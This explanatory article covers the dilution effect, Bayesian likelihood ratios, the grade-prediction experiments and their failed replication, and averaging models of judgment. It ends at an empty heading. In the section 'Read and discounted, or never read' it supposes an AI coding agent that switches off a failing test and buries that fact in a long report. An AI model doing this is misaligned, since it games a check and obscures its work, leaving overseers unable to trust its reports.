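# The dilution effect: how irrelevant information weakens judgments from diagnostic facts

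## Diagnostic facts, irrelevant details and how a fact loses force

The dilution effect, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s, occurs when a fact that helps answer a question influences people's judgments less because it comes with irrelevant details. The usual example is a student who studies 31 hours a week. People who know only this predict high grades. If they also learn that he is cheerful and plays tennis a few times a month, they predict grades closer to the average, although neither detail has any obvious connection with his coursework. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) measured this shift in *Accountability*. They told undergraduates that the average grade at their university was about 3.0 and described either the 31-hour student or one who studied 3 hours. Predictions were 0.575 grade points from the average when based on study hours alone, and 0.315 points from it when the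 irrelevant details were added.

Researchers have since reported similar shifts in other judgments, such as ratings of products (*The conversational basis for the dilution effect*) and of a person's moral character (*The Moral Dilution Effect*). But the effect is less dependable than these studies suggest. Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) repeated the grade task with 796 participants and found no dilution (*Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*).

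### What makes a fact diagnostic

A fact is diagnostic if it is more likely under one answer than under another. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio: the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, the rule of probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then takes a short form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

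Suppose the claim is that the student belongs to the top half of his class. With no information about him, the probability is 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Suppose also that a 31-hour study week is four times as common in the top half as in the bottom half (an invented figure). Learning that he studies 31 hours a week multiplies the odds by this ratio, so they become 4 to 1 and the probability rises to 80%. If cheerful students are equally common in both halves, the ratio for cheerfulness is 1, and learning that he is cheerful leaves the probability at 80%. Twenty more details with a ratio of 1 wouldn't change it either. Information with a ratio of 1 is called nondiagnostic, or irrelevant.

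Whether a fact is diagnostic therefore depends on the question being asked. Knowing that a student plays tennis may be useless for predicting the student's grades but very useful for predicting whether the student owns a racket.

People can mistake a detail that supports neither answer for evidence that the chances are even, as Kahneman and Tversky (1973) showed in *On the Psychology of Prediction*. They asked for the probability that a man drawn from a group of 100 was an engineer. Some participants were told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. With no description of the man, they answered 70% and 30%, which is correct. The same participants also judged a sketch of Dick, who is 30, married without children, able, motivated and popular with his colleagues. Kahneman and Tversky had written the sketch to be useless for telling engineers from lawyers.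 The median answer was 50% in both sets of participants, but the right answers were still 70% and 30% because the likelihood ratio was about 1.

Predicting grades involves many possible answers instead of two, so a detail is irrelevant only if it is equally likely at every grade level. "He is a thoroughly average student" is diagnostic, because it is more likely to be true of someone with a 3.0 than of someone with a 2.0 or a 4.0. It should therefore pull a high prediction down.

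### How researchers establish that a detail is irrelevant

Most experiments with described people use ratings by readers outside the main study to identify which facts are diagnostic. Tetlock and Boettger gave 45 undergraduates a list of 50 items about a student and asked whether each item, on its own, suggested a very high grade average, suggested a very low one, or was of no value. An item counted as nondiagnostic if at least 80% of the raters said it was of no value. Fifteen other people then read the nondiagnostic items as a set and saw no sign of grades above or below average. Another 40 people could call an item a sign of *average* grades, but more than 80% of them did not do so for any given nondiagnostic item.

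These checks rule out a lot, but the people who later make the predictions may disagree with the raters about which details are irrelevant. Some participants who expected an interview about their impressions did treat such details as relevant. One took the student's cheerfulness for superficiality, and another decided that occasional sport meant high energy and so better grades.

The raters also judged the details without knowing about the 31 hours. Once a reader does know, the relevant ratio compares strong and weak students among those who study 31 hours, and a detail that doesn't distinguish strong from weak students overall could still do so within that group. Peters and Rothbart make a similar psychological argument in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*. They argue that items raters call nondiagnostic change how well the person fits the reader's picture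 of the category, here the hard-working student.

But the mismatch between raters and judges is probably not the whole explanation. In *Separating the wheat from the chaff*, Kemmelmeier (2004) had people sort the relevant items from the irrelevant ones themselves, and their judgments still showed dilution.

The alternative is to state the probabilities in the task. Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Yourself*, asked participants which of two urns was the source of a series of balls. The urns held different proportions of two colours but the same proportion of white balls, so a white ball had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and the participants had the information they needed to see this. The draws were also independent once the urn was fixed, so no earlier ball could make a white one informative. That closes the gap that ratings leave open. (A participant may still *feel*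 that a white ball must mean something, as Albertazzi and colleagues acknowledge, but then the mistake is unambiguously the participant's.)

Urn problems leave no doubt about which details are irrelevant, but they bear little resemblance to ordinary life, where nobody states the probabilities. Albertazzi and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory, a detail that looks irrelevant may still carry information about the question, the credibility of the source, or the reliability of earlier evidence. For example, a witness who remembers the pattern on the tablecloth has not helped to identify the thief, but a listener could reasonably put more trust in the rest of her memory. Descriptions of people are closer to the material that readers actually meet, but it is hard to be sure which details in them are irrelevant.

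### Weak support and contrary evidence

Extra information is often relevant even when it is unimpressive, and readers should respond to it. For the student at 80%, the odds are 4 to 1. A weakly supporting detail with a likelihood ratio of 1.25 raises the odds to 5 to 1 and the probability to 83%. A contrary detail with a ratio of 0.5 lowers the odds to 2 to 1 and the probability to 67%. Someone who drops from 80% to 67% after hearing the contrary detail is not showing the dilution effect, because the evidence as a whole has become weaker.

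Tetlock and Boettger tested these cases on separate groups. Participants who learned that the 31-hour student found most of his courses boring and disliked intellectual activities (or that the 3-hour student enjoyed his) made predictions only 0.175 from the average, compared with 0.575 for participants who learned only the study hours. Contradictory facts like these should move predictions toward the average, and they did so more than the irrelevant details. Participants who received extra facts consistent with the study hours made predictions slightly further from the average, at 0.67, but the difference from 0.575 was too small to be statistically reliable.

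*The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* defines dilution more broadly, to include cases where weak positive evidence, added to strong positive evidence, reduces belief. By the arithmetic above, this looks like a clearer mistake than ordinary dilution, since the probability should have gone up. People do make this mistake. In an essay on faint praise, Lombrozo (2013) writes that weak evidence is sometimes worse than no evidence, at least for human judges.

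But weak support usually comes from someone who chose to offer it, and the choice is itself evidence. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect (2021)* models a listener who infers what state of the world would have led a speaker to share what they did. If a referee's warmest remark about a candidate concerns her punctuality, the reader may reasonably conclude that the referee had nothing better to offer. Punctuality alone has a ratio a little above 1 for being a good employee, but the referee's choice of it may well have a ratio below 1, in which case the reader is right to think less of the candidate. The reader can't make this kind of inference from a white ball, because nobody selected it.

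In what follows, then, "irrelevant" means a likelihood ratio of 1 and nothing looser.

### Read and discounted, or never read

A decisive fact can also fail to influence a reader who never takes it in. Suppose an AI coding agent reports that it switched off a failing test, and the sentence sits among forty true but unimportant ones about file names and running times. One reader takes in the whole report and is only mildly worried. This is dilution, because the reader noticed the fact but gave it less weight than it would have had alone. Another reader has ten such reports to get through, skims, and misses the sentence. This is information overload, in which more information arrives than a person can process in the time available.

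Dilution and overload can lead to the same outcome, as when both readers approve the work, but their causes have little in common. Dilution does not need much text. In the grade experiment, the irrelevant material was a handful of short statements, and participants had five minutes to think about the student and write down their thoughts before making a prediction, so they had ample time to take in the study hours. One proposed mechanism is that people average the items they read instead of adding them up, so even a single neutral sentence could move the result towards neutral. Overload depends on the volume of material and the time available. Studies of overload, many of them with managers and experts, examine how decisions change as the amount of material grows.

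A final judgment on its own often cannot show which of the two has occurred. *Improving judgment accuracy by sequential adjustment*, which includes experiments on diamond prices and cars' fuel economy, starts from the observation that people under-use highly valid cues when these appear together with cues of little or no validity. A poor estimate of a diamond's price is compatible with having discounted the good cue and with having barely looked at it. To separate the possibilities somebody has to measure the reading as well as the answer. *How context influences the processing of relevant information and judgment accuracy*, a study of people diagnosing misconceptions, did count the pieces of information that its participants processed. In cases where a participant formed one hypothesis and kept it to the end, the average was 2.84 pieces; where the participant considered several hypotheses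 or changed to another, it was 3.66. Whatever lay in the unprocessed remainder had no weight to lose. (This is selective reading more than overload proper, but the measurement is the right kind.)

A cruder check is to ask readers afterwards what the report contained. If they diluted the fact rather than missed it, they should be able to repeat it.

### When a milder judgment is a mistake

If the added details have a likelihood ratio of 1, the correct judgment is the same with or without them. So if people's judgments differ between the two cases, at least one must be wrong, but the difference alone doesn't show which. This section has so far assumed that the judgment made from the diagnostic fact alone was the good one. That judgment may have been too extreme, in which case the less extreme one could be more accurate.

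There is good reason to distrust first judgments. In statistical prediction, the weaker the evidence, the closer a forecast should stay to the average. Forecasts should vary as much as the outcomes do when the evidence is perfect, and not at all when it is worthless. Kahneman and Tversky found that people neglect this. Participants predicted students' grade averages from percentile scores. When the score was the student's own grade percentile, predictions rose by 0.030 of a grade point per percentile point. When it came from a test of mental concentration, predictions rose by 0.029, though they should have risen much less because participants knew that scores on the test varied with mood and sleep.

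Study hours do not strongly predict grades either. A VoxEU article on University of Toronto students reports that those one standard deviation above average in study time have grades that are, on average, 0.15 of a standard deviation higher. The grade forecast for a student two standard deviations above average in study time should therefore be only 0.3 of a standard deviation above average. *Why study time does not predict grade point average across college students (2005)* also calls the amount of study a poor predictor.

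Ohio State University's *The Secret To Academic Success* (2000) allows a rough estimate of how much a student's study time should change a prediction of his grades. It describes 79 students who studied about 20 hours a week on average, with each additional hour associated with a GPA 0.025 points higher. At that rate, a student who studies 31 hours a week should be about 0.28 points above the average GPA and one who studies 3 hours about 0.43 below it, an average distance of 0.35. In the 1989 experiment, participants' predictions differed from the average by 0.575 without the irrelevant details and by 0.315 with them, so the "diluted" predictions were much closer to the estimate. The sample is small and comes from agricultural economics classes at a different university, so the near-match may be luck, but it is some evidence against calling the milder prediction a mistake.

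Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2020), in *A dilution effect without dilution*, tested this with a task that had objectively correct answers. Across five experiments, adding nondiagnostic evidence again weakened people's judgments. Participants were fairly accurate when they judged the diagnostic and nondiagnostic evidence together, but they overestimated the diagnostic evidence when they saw it alone. The best-fitting explanation was that people who see only one piece of evidence fill in the "missing" piece themselves, in a biased way. They would have nothing to fill in once they were given the irrelevant piece.

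Irrelevant details don't reliably correct overconfidence. In the 80% example, a reader who started at 90% and dropped to 80% on hearing about the tennis would reach the right number by accident, but the same drop would take a reader who started at 80% down to 70% for no good reason.

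## The grade-prediction experiments and the attempt to repeat them

The dilution effect takes its name from a 1981 paper by Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley, *The Dilution Effect*. Troutman and Shanteau had reported something similar with coloured beads four years earlier, but Nisbett and his colleagues studied judgments about people. *Attitudes toward Groups and Behavioral Intentions toward individual Group Members* (Fein and Hilton, 1992) describes an experiment by Nisbett and his colleagues in which participants predicted how strong an electric shock a student would tolerate. Participants who knew only the student's subject expected an engineering student to tolerate more than a music student. Those who also learned personal details, such as that the student was Catholic, predicted a smaller difference.

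The researchers had asked other people beforehand which facts were useful for the prediction, and Tetlock and Boettger later modelled their own ratings on this procedure. A fact counted as "diagnostic" if people believed it was informative, so the experiment didn't depend on whether engineers actually tolerate stronger shocks.

It also didn't depend on knowing what an average person would tolerate. Suppose people who know only the subject predict 60 units for the engineer and 40 for the musician, while people who have also read the extra details predict 55 and 45 (invented numbers). The extra details have halved the gap between the two predictions, which is dilution wherever the neutral point lies.

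Nisbett and his colleagues' results suggested that a stereotype may influence judgments of a particular person less once the judge knows something else about that person, even something irrelevant. For example, someone could hold firm views about engineers in general but apply them only weakly to an engineer they know is Catholic.

The example of the student who studies 3 or 31 hours a week comes from the same research. Tetlock and Boettger credit the 1981 paper and a 1982 follow-up by Zukier with showing that people drew strong conclusions about grades from study hours, then moderated them, sometimes dramatically, when they learned details such as how many plants the student kept. These experiments became the standard demonstration of the effect.

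### A replication with 796 participants

Highhouse and colleagues preregistered their repetition of the grade task, fixing the design and analysis before they collected data. Participants predicted a student's grade average either from diagnostic information alone or from the same information with irrelevant details added, such as that the student described himself as cheerful. The diagnostic information pointed to high grades for some participants and to low grades for others. The researchers also varied the materials, a method called stimulus sampling, so that the result would not depend on the peculiarities of a single description.

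They found no evidence of dilution. Because they considered these conditions close to ideal for detecting it, they concluded that the effect is less robust than psychologists had claimed.

This study is much more precise than the earlier work. In Tetlock and Boettger's experiment, the drop from 0.575 to 0.315 grade points came from comparing two groups of 20 people. Their test statistic implies that the 95% confidence interval for the drop ran from roughly 0.11 to 0.41 grade points. Their data were therefore consistent with a large effect or a fairly modest one, but not with zero effect.

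With 796 people, the margin of error is much smaller. If half of them saw the irrelevant details, and predictions varied from person to person as much as they did in 1989, the margin of error for the drop would be about 0.03 grade points either way. If predictions varied twice as much, it would be about 0.07. Under either assumption, a drop of 0.26 would have been almost impossible to miss, and even a drop of 0.11 would probably have shown up. The replication could still have missed a very small dilution, but a drop of 0.02 grade points would hardly matter to anyone making a decision.

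So something about the two studies differed, or the early result was partly luck.

### Small samples and missing failures

An experiment with few participants can detect only large effects, so when it does detect one, the estimate tends to be too high. With two groups of 20 and the spread of answers seen in 1989, the drop had to reach about 0.15 grade points to count as statistically reliable. If the real drop were 0.05, only about one such experiment in ten would reach that threshold, and every one that did so in the expected direction would give an estimate at least three times too large. If journals published only those experiments, readers would see a series of successful results with inflated effects.

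This very likely explains some of the gap in *size* between the early results and the later one. It is harder to explain the early successes entirely this way, because that would require around nine failures for every success. If the real drop were 0.10, it would require only about three failures per success, but the replication had a good chance of detecting a drop that large.

Researchers can also get a reliable-looking result without hiding any experiments. If they decide which participants or measures to count after seeing the data, they have several chances to find an effect. Preregistration removes those chances. There is no particular reason to suspect Nisbett, Zukier or Tetlock of doing this, but preregistration was not normal in psychology in the 1980s, so their papers lack that safeguard.

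The early successes were also less independent than they look. When several irrelevant items scored about equally well in their ratings, Tetlock and Boettger chose the ones already used by Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley or by Zukier alone. This made their study easier to compare with the earlier ones, but any odd feature of those items could carry over from one experiment to the next.

### The choice of irrelevant details

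Three studies that Fein and Hilton published in 1989 give direct evidence that the choice of items matters. They distinguish between two kinds of useless information. If the question is how health-conscious a man is, knowing how he gets on with his parents doesn't help much, but people find that sort of fact useful for many other judgments about a person. Fein and Hilton call it pseudorelevant. They call a fact clearly irrelevant if it is useless for nearly any judgment, such as the fact that he bought a notebook before his first class. Pseudorelevant details consistently weakened the influence of stereotypes in the studies, while clearly irrelevant details had very little effect.

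Their 1992 experiment applied the distinction to voting. Democrats and Republicans read about a candidate from one of the two parties, along with either pseudorelevant or clearly irrelevant details. When the details were pseudorelevant, participants' willingness to vote for the candidate followed their attitude to the party less closely, and they saw the candidate as less representative of the party. This fits the explanation that dilution occurs because the added details make a person seem less similar to a category.

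Peters and Rothbart attribute the 1981 result to this kind of poor fit. They concluded from two experiments that other, equally useless items could leave the prediction unchanged or make it more extreme.

If that is right, a replication with varied materials might find no average effect because some details made predictions less extreme and others made them more extreme. Stimulus sampling would then have correctly shown that irrelevant information doesn't dilute grade predictions in general, even though some of it does. Comparing the results item by item would test this. A detail that makes a hard-working student seem less like the typical hard worker should weaken the prediction, while a detail that fits the type should not.

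This explanation is not entirely satisfactory, though. Highhouse and colleagues kept the cheerful student rather than using only details such as notebooks and lunch menus. Cheerfulness seems pseudorelevant, since people would consider it in many judgments about a person, so on Fein and Hilton's account it should have diluted the prediction.

Fein and Hilton, discussing voting, describe another kind of influence that averages can hide. Readers may interpret the same detail differently, with some thinking better of the candidate and others worse. If the same happened with grades, the detail could affect every reader without changing the average, so a result of "no dilution" doesn't establish that people ignored the irrelevant material. If they were reading meanings into it at random, their predictions should vary more than those of people who saw only the study hours.

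### Different people, or a different starting point

The replication came forty years after the first grade-prediction experiments, and participants may have changed in that time. They may have become more used to questionnaires that contain filler. In ordinary conversation, people usually mention things they consider relevant, and participants may assume that an experimenter does the same. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* found that irrelevant details stopped diluting judgments of a product when the researchers called this assumption into question. People who have filled in many online surveys might drop the assumption without being told to.

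But people haven't stopped showing dilution altogether. *The Moral Dilution Effect*, published in 2025, reports four studies with a total of 2,535 participants, in which judgments of both good and bad people became less extreme when their descriptions included irrelevant details. Any change in participants would therefore have to affect grade predictions but have little effect on judgments of character. Perhaps people have firmer ideas about grades than they used to, or different ideas about what an average grade is, but this is guesswork.

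Dilution can also disappear because the undiluted judgment is milder, since the effect is the difference between a group that sees the irrelevant details and one that doesn't. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* illustrates this with simple visual stimuli. Its participants estimated likelihood ratios, so the researchers could compare each estimate with the correct value as well as with other estimates. The error was in the judgments participants made when they saw only diagnostic evidence, as in Sanborn and colleagues' later experiments.

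In the grade task, this would mean that the early participants overreacted to the figure of 31 hours when it was given alone, and that the later ones may not have. Comparing the predictions that people made from study hours alone in the two periods would test this. If the later predictions were already close to the average, the irrelevant details would have had little overreaction to reduce. The explanation fails if the later predictions were just as extreme as the earlier ones.

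### An easy retreat to the average

Tetlock and Boettger told participants to predict an average grade, about 3.0, if they felt that they had no useful information. This gave everyone the same neutral point and made the distance from neutral easy to calculate. It may also have made 3.0 an easy default. A participant who had just read that Robert plays tennis, is honest and has never dated anyone for longer than two months might reasonably wonder whether this was the sort of useless information the instruction referred to, and move the prediction towards 3.0.

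Tetlock and Boettger asked raters whether each item suggests an average student, but that doesn't rule this out. An item can give no information about Robert's grades and still remind participants that there is a recommended answer for people who know nothing. Participants who saw only the study hours had the same instruction but much less reason to think it applied to them.

Two 1998 experiments on juror decisions are relevant here because the researchers did not give participants a midpoint. The first added positive, negative or neutral information about the defendant's character to a criminal case. This information changed participants' attitudes towards the defendant but did not dilute their judgments of guilt. Participants had evidently taken in the character information but kept it separate from the question of guilt.

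The lack of a marked midpoint could explain that result, but so could the amount of diagnostic evidence in the cases, which was greater than in earlier dilution experiments. The second experiment therefore varied that amount. Irrelevant information diluted judgments of guilt when there was little diagnostic evidence, but not when there was more. Neither experiment supplied a midpoint, so dilution can't require one, though a marked midpoint could still have enlarged the effect in the grade task.

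### How much diagnostic evidence there is

The juror experiments are more informative about the amount of evidence than about the scale. If a case rests on one diagnostic fact, a few irrelevant ones make up most of what the juror has to think about. If the case has several more diagnostic facts, the same irrelevant material is only a small part of it. The result is roughly what one would expect if people average the items they read, but also if jurors stop looking for further clues once a case seems clear, so it doesn't settle how dilution works.

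It also does not show whether the number of diagnostic facts or their combined strength protects against dilution, because adding evidence to a case normally increases both. One very strong piece of evidence might resist dilution as well as five moderate ones. Testing this would mean comparing cases that are equally strong overall but contain different numbers of diagnostic facts.

The juror result does not explain the failed replication, because it implies that dilution should be easiest to find in thin cases like the original grade task. That task supplies one telling fact, the number of hours studied, and surrounds it with irrelevant ones. The juror experiments would have offered an explanation if Highhouse and colleagues had found no dilution with a long academic record full of informative marks.

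The most plausible explanations so far seem to be that small samples inflated the estimates and that the effect depends on particular items, and both could easily be true. If a real effect appears with some details and not others, a small literature that reuses its best materials would tend to overstate it. Changes in the participants and a marked midpoint may have contributed, but there is less reason to believe that either made the difference.

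### Which claims lose support

The failed replication most directly affects the claim that irrelevant personal details make people's predictions of academic performance more moderate. The early experiments are not enough to support this claim, and the example of the 31-hour student is better treated as an illustration of dilution than as proof of it.

Claims about hiring are affected too, because researchers have used dilution to explain why interviews might do harm. *Belief in Unstructured Interviews* (2021) argues that an interview without fixed questions gives the interviewer many observations with little or no diagnostic value, which can weaken the influence of better information about the candidate. It cites the 1981 and 1982 experiments along with Peters and Rothbart's. Highhouse and colleagues say that the implications of dilution for personnel selection remain unclear.

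Unstructured interviews may still make predictions worse for reasons other than dilution. An interviewer could be impressed by charm, or could give more weight to a confident but empty answer than to a poor record. Employers can test whether their interviews help, without relying on the grade experiments, by checking whether forecasts made with the interview match candidates' later performance better than forecasts made from the written record alone.

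The conclusion about stereotypes is more secure, but still uncertain. It rests on the shock experiment and later studies such as Fein and Hilton's, none of which Highhouse and colleagues repeated. But the shock experiment came out of the same research programme as the grade task, so a failure in one is some reason to doubt the other. If Fein and Hilton are right, the conclusion also has to be narrowed, because details that appear to reveal something about a person weaken the stereotype but trivial ones mostly don't.

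Studies of the dilution effect in judgments of moral character have used larger samples than the original grade-prediction experiments. *The Moral Dilution Effect* tested whether irrelevant details soften judgments by making the person seem more human, and found that this was not the reason. The effect was more robust for bad people than for good ones. These studies can show that irrelevant details change people's judgments, but not whether the milder judgments are less accurate, because there is no agreed measure of moral character to check them against.

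The failed replication doesn't undermine the results of experiments with urns and visual stimuli, since those tasks don't depend on people's idea of a hard-working student. But those results can't make up for the failure to replicate the grade result, because a person who misjudges coloured balls might still know that tennis is irrelevant to grades.

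## Averaging evidence instead of adding it up

The oldest explanation of dilution is that people average pieces of evidence when they should add them up. Averaging is right for some questions. If five thermometers in a room show slightly different temperatures, their mean is a good estimate, and a middling reading should lower an estimate based on a high one. But evidence about which of two claims is true accumulates, so an item that supports neither claim should not change the total.

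Norman Anderson, an American psychologist, developed a general averaging rule from the 1960s onwards to describe how people turn several pieces of information into one judgment, such as an impression of a stranger from a list of adjectives. The rule is:

R = (w₀s₀ + Σ wᵢsᵢ) / (w₀ + Σ wᵢ)

R is the person's judgment. Each sᵢ is the value of one item on the judgment scale. For a grade prediction, that value is the grade average the item would suggest by itself. Each wᵢ is the item's weight, or how much it counts. The person's impression before learning anything is s₀, and w₀ is its weight. Σ means the sum of the terms after it over all the items. *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes* (Lopes, 1981) gives a shorter version in which the weights add up to 1, so no division is needed.

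Suppose someone begins with an impression of 3.0, the average grade, and gives it a weight of 1. They think that 31 hours of study a week points to a grade average of 3.8, and they give this a weight of 2. (All the weights here are assumptions.) The prediction is:

(1 × 3.0 + 2 × 3.8) / (1 + 2) = 10.6 / 3 = 3.53

Now they learn four irrelevant details. Each has a neutral value of 3.0 and a small weight of 0.5:

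(10.6 + 4 × 0.5 × 3.0) / (3 + 2) = 16.6 / 5 = 3.32

The four neutral details have moved the prediction 40% of the way back to the average, although none of them suggests a below-average student. The study hours contribute 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 to the distance from 3.0, and the rule divides this 1.6 by the total weight, which the neutral details have raised from 3 to 5. Ten such details would bring the prediction down to 3.20 and twenty to 3.12. The first lowers it by almost 0.08 of a grade point and the twentieth by only about 0.005, so if people do average, a short aside can weaken a judgment more than its length suggests.

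Under an adding rule, each item moves the judgment by its own amount, whatever else the person knows. If the study hours add 0.53 to the starting value of 3.0 and each neutral detail adds nothing, the prediction is 3.53 however many neutral details there are. Bayes' rule is an adding rule when the odds are expressed as logarithms, because multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio is the same as adding the ratio's logarithm to the log odds. Nondiagnostic information has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so it adds nothing.

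The two rules also differ in how extreme a judgment good evidence can produce. With averaging, a second cue with a value of 3.8 and a weight of 2 would raise the first prediction from 3.53 to 3.64, but no number of such cues could raise it above 3.8. Lopes points out that an average always lies within the range of its items, while the correct conclusion must often be more extreme than any of them. If two independent witnesses each justify a probability of 80%, starting from even odds, together they justify odds of 16 to 1, or 94%.

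Averaging would also explain why irrelevant information diluted jurors' judgments only in cases with little diagnostic evidence. If there are five cues like the study hours instead of one, the same four neutral details lower the prediction from 3.73 to 3.62. This moves it 15% of the way back to the average, compared with 40% when there is only one cue.

But a researcher who sets the weights in an averaging model after seeing the data can match almost any amount of dilution, including none, so a good fit proves little. It's also unclear why people would give weight to a detail they know is useless, though they seem to, at least when they judge products. Meyvis and Janiszewski (2002), in *Consumers' Beliefs about Product Benefits*, found that irrelevant information weakened people's belief that a product would deliver a benefit, even after they had acknowledged that the information was irrelevant.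 If averaging is the reason, an item's weight depends on something other than how relevant people think it is.

### Beads from two boxes

James Shanteau tested the averaging rule in 1975 with a task that has a correct answer. One box held 70% white beads and 30% red, and another held the reverse. An experimenter drew beads from one of the boxes, putting each bead back before drawing the next. After every two beads, participants estimated the probability that the beads came from the mostly white box.

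In one condition the beads came out in the order white, white, white, red, white, red. A white bead is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly white box as from the other, so the first two beads have a likelihood ratio of 49/9, or about 5.4. If the odds start even, the probability of the mostly white box is then 84.5%. The next two beads are one white and one red, as are the last two, and in each pair the ratios of 7/3 and 3/7 cancel. The correct answer is therefore 84.5% after two, four and six beads.

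*The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* reports mean judgments of 69.3% after two beads, 64.0% after four and 60.6% after six. Each uninformative pair moved the mean closer to 50%.

The averaging rule fits these figures well. If each mixed pair counts as one neutral item, with its weight set by the fall from 69.3% to 64.0%, the rule predicts 61.0% for the third judgment, close to the actual 60.6%. Other rules fit just as well. If people instead gave up the same share of their remaining confidence after every mixed pair, the third judgment would be 60.2%, which is also 0.4 points off. The three means show that neutral evidence pulled people towards the middle, but they aren't enough to identify the exact arithmetic.

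Troutman and Shanteau followed this up in 1977 by studying inferences from nondiagnostic information. Albertazzi and colleagues say that probability judgments in that study shifted towards 0.5 after nondiagnostic samples. They also note that Troutman and Shanteau chose the sequences in advance, whereas their own experiment drew its signals at random.

Participants in the bead task were already too cautious before they saw any neutral evidence, since 69.3% is 15 points below the correct answer. Psychologists call this conservatism, and it was one of the best-supported findings in the study of judgment when Lopes wrote. She lists three possible causes: people may underestimate how strong a sample's evidence is, combine samples badly, or avoid the ends of the response scale. Only bad combination readily explains why judgments fell after a mixed pair. A dislike of extreme answers might keep someone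 from saying 84%, but it wouldn't explain a drop from 69% to 64%.

The fall has another possible explanation. Each mixed pair ended with a red bead, and people often give too much weight to whatever they saw last. Lopes's own experiments contain an example. She asked students to imagine that they were machinists looking after a milling machine. In the second of her two experiments, the machine needed one kind of maintenance if it tended to make 75% of its parts too large, and another if it tended to make 75% too small. The students saw a sample of ten parts, rated their belief on a scale, then saw ten more parts from the same machine and revised the rating.

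Suppose one sample has one large part and nine small ones, and the other has eight large and two small. Together they contain nine large parts and eleven small ones, so the probability that the machine makes its parts too large is 10%, regardless of the order of the samples. Students rated this on a scale from 0 (certainly too small) to 1 (certainly too large). Those who saw the mostly large sample first ended at an average of 0.28, which correctly favors "too small". Those who saw it second ended at an average of 0.59, which wrongly favors "too large".

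If something similar happened within a pair of beads, Shanteau's participants may have lowered their estimates because they had just seen a red bead, rather than because they averaged in a neutral pair. This doubt always applies when evidence is neutral because two informative items cancel. Using a ball of a third colour, equally common in both urns, avoids this problem.

### Averaging without calculating

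Few people would knowingly calculate a weighted mean of their evidence, but Lopes suggests that they get qualitatively the same result by adjusting their current judgment each time they consider something new. Each revised judgment lies somewhere between the old one and the value of the new item. For example, someone who is 69% confident and then considers evidence they would rate at 50% ends up between the two.

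This habit also explains the trouble with the order of samples. Once the student has turned the first ten parts into a position on the scale, she compares the next ten with that position, not with the first ten parts. So she may never notice that the first sample was more lopsided.

An experiment by Eils, Seaver and Edwards (1977), reported in *Developing the Technology of Probabilistic Inference*, supports the idea that people find averages easier. The researchers wanted to improve people's judgments from several samples. As Lopes describes it, one group rated their total certainty from all the samples together, which is the usual task. The other group rated their *average* certainty per sample, and the researchers calculated the total from that. These calculated totals were slightly too extreme, but closer to the correct answers than the totals people gave directly. People could apparently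 judge the strength of the evidence reasonably well, but went wrong when accumulating it.

### Neutral evidence that people ignored

In 2004, LaBella and Koehler used urns with stated contents and sequences chosen in advance, as Troutman and Shanteau had, but got a different result. Their participants did not show dilution when they revised their beliefs one step at a time. According to Albertazzi and colleagues, the participants largely ignored the neutral evidence, as Bayes' rule requires.

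This result is especially awkward for Lopes's version of averaging. People should adjust a running judgment most readily when evidence arrives in sequence and they have to state a new number after each item, but LaBella and Koehler's participants did not change their judgments after neutral items under those conditions. The averaging rule could still hold if the neutral items had a weight of zero, but then it would not explain why neutral items have weight in one urn experiment and none in another.

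The result probably doesn't count against dilution in general. Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues (2013), in *Dilution Effects in Perceptual Information Integration*, list the same paper among the studies that have replicated the effect, so the failure seems to concern judgments that people make step by step. A plausible reason is that someone who has just said 70% and then sees an uninformative ball can ask whether it changes anything, and answer no. Someone who receives all the evidence at once has no earlier number to keep and must form a single impression. Dilution would then be more likely when diagnostic and irrelevant facts arrive together in one description. But this can't explain why the participants of Shanteau and of Troutman and Shanteau, who also judged in sequence, did move towards the middle.

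Some other findings don't fit averaging with neutral items, whatever the weights. Averaging in a neutral item can only move a judgment towards neutral, so it can't produce the more extreme predictions that Peters and Rothbart found with some useless details. In the clue experiment by Albertazzi and colleagues, people often went from a confident belief to exactly 0.5 after a neutral item. Averaging would produce that result only if they gave no weight to everything they had learned before.

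The failed replication of the grade task is also a problem for the averaging explanation. If people routinely averaged, the 796 participants should have shown some dilution. Either they gave the irrelevant details almost no weight, or they were not averaging.

### When the error lies in the single fact

If people average evidence, they should make their error when they combine the diagnostic and irrelevant items. Sanborn and colleagues instead place the error in the judgment people make from the diagnostic evidence alone.

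Their explanation is that people fill in missing evidence in a biased way. Suppose an object has two features, and the first supports a claim with a likelihood ratio of 4. Starting from even odds, that should make the claim 80% likely. Someone who can't see the second feature may assume that it also supports the claim, with a ratio of 1.5. The two ratios multiply to 6, so the person says 86%. When the second feature turns out to be neutral, the imagined support disappears and the person says 80%. Someone who compared only the two answers would think that the neutral feature had diluted the evidence.

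Guessing at a hidden feature from a visible one is often reasonable. If students who study for 31 hours also tend to attend their lectures, a listener can fairly assume that this student does. But it is a mistake to count the assumed attendance as extra evidence. A correctly estimated likelihood ratio for 31 hours already reflects everything that usually goes with long hours, including attendance, so adding attendance counts the same support twice.

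Sanborn and colleagues' account fits the bead task badly, though if it were right about dilution in general, there would be no faulty combination for the averaging rule to explain. Shanteau's participants *underestimated* the diagnostic evidence when they saw it alone, at 69.3% against a correct 84.5%, so they had not added imagined support that the neutral pairs could remove. The neutral pairs moved their estimates further from the correct answer. The task also leaves no obvious gap to fill, because two beads are a complete sample and the next two are just more beads, whereas an object with one feature hidden leaves a gap that people can fill with imagination.

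At least two processes probably produce the same pattern. When a description is plainly incomplete, people may overrate a single fact and then correct themselves. When evidence comes in self-contained samples, their initial judgment may already be too weak, and they may then weaken it further. Researchers can distinguish these processes by using tasks with a correct answer, such as the one in *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, but could not do so with the original grade experiments.

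### Weak evidence on the right side

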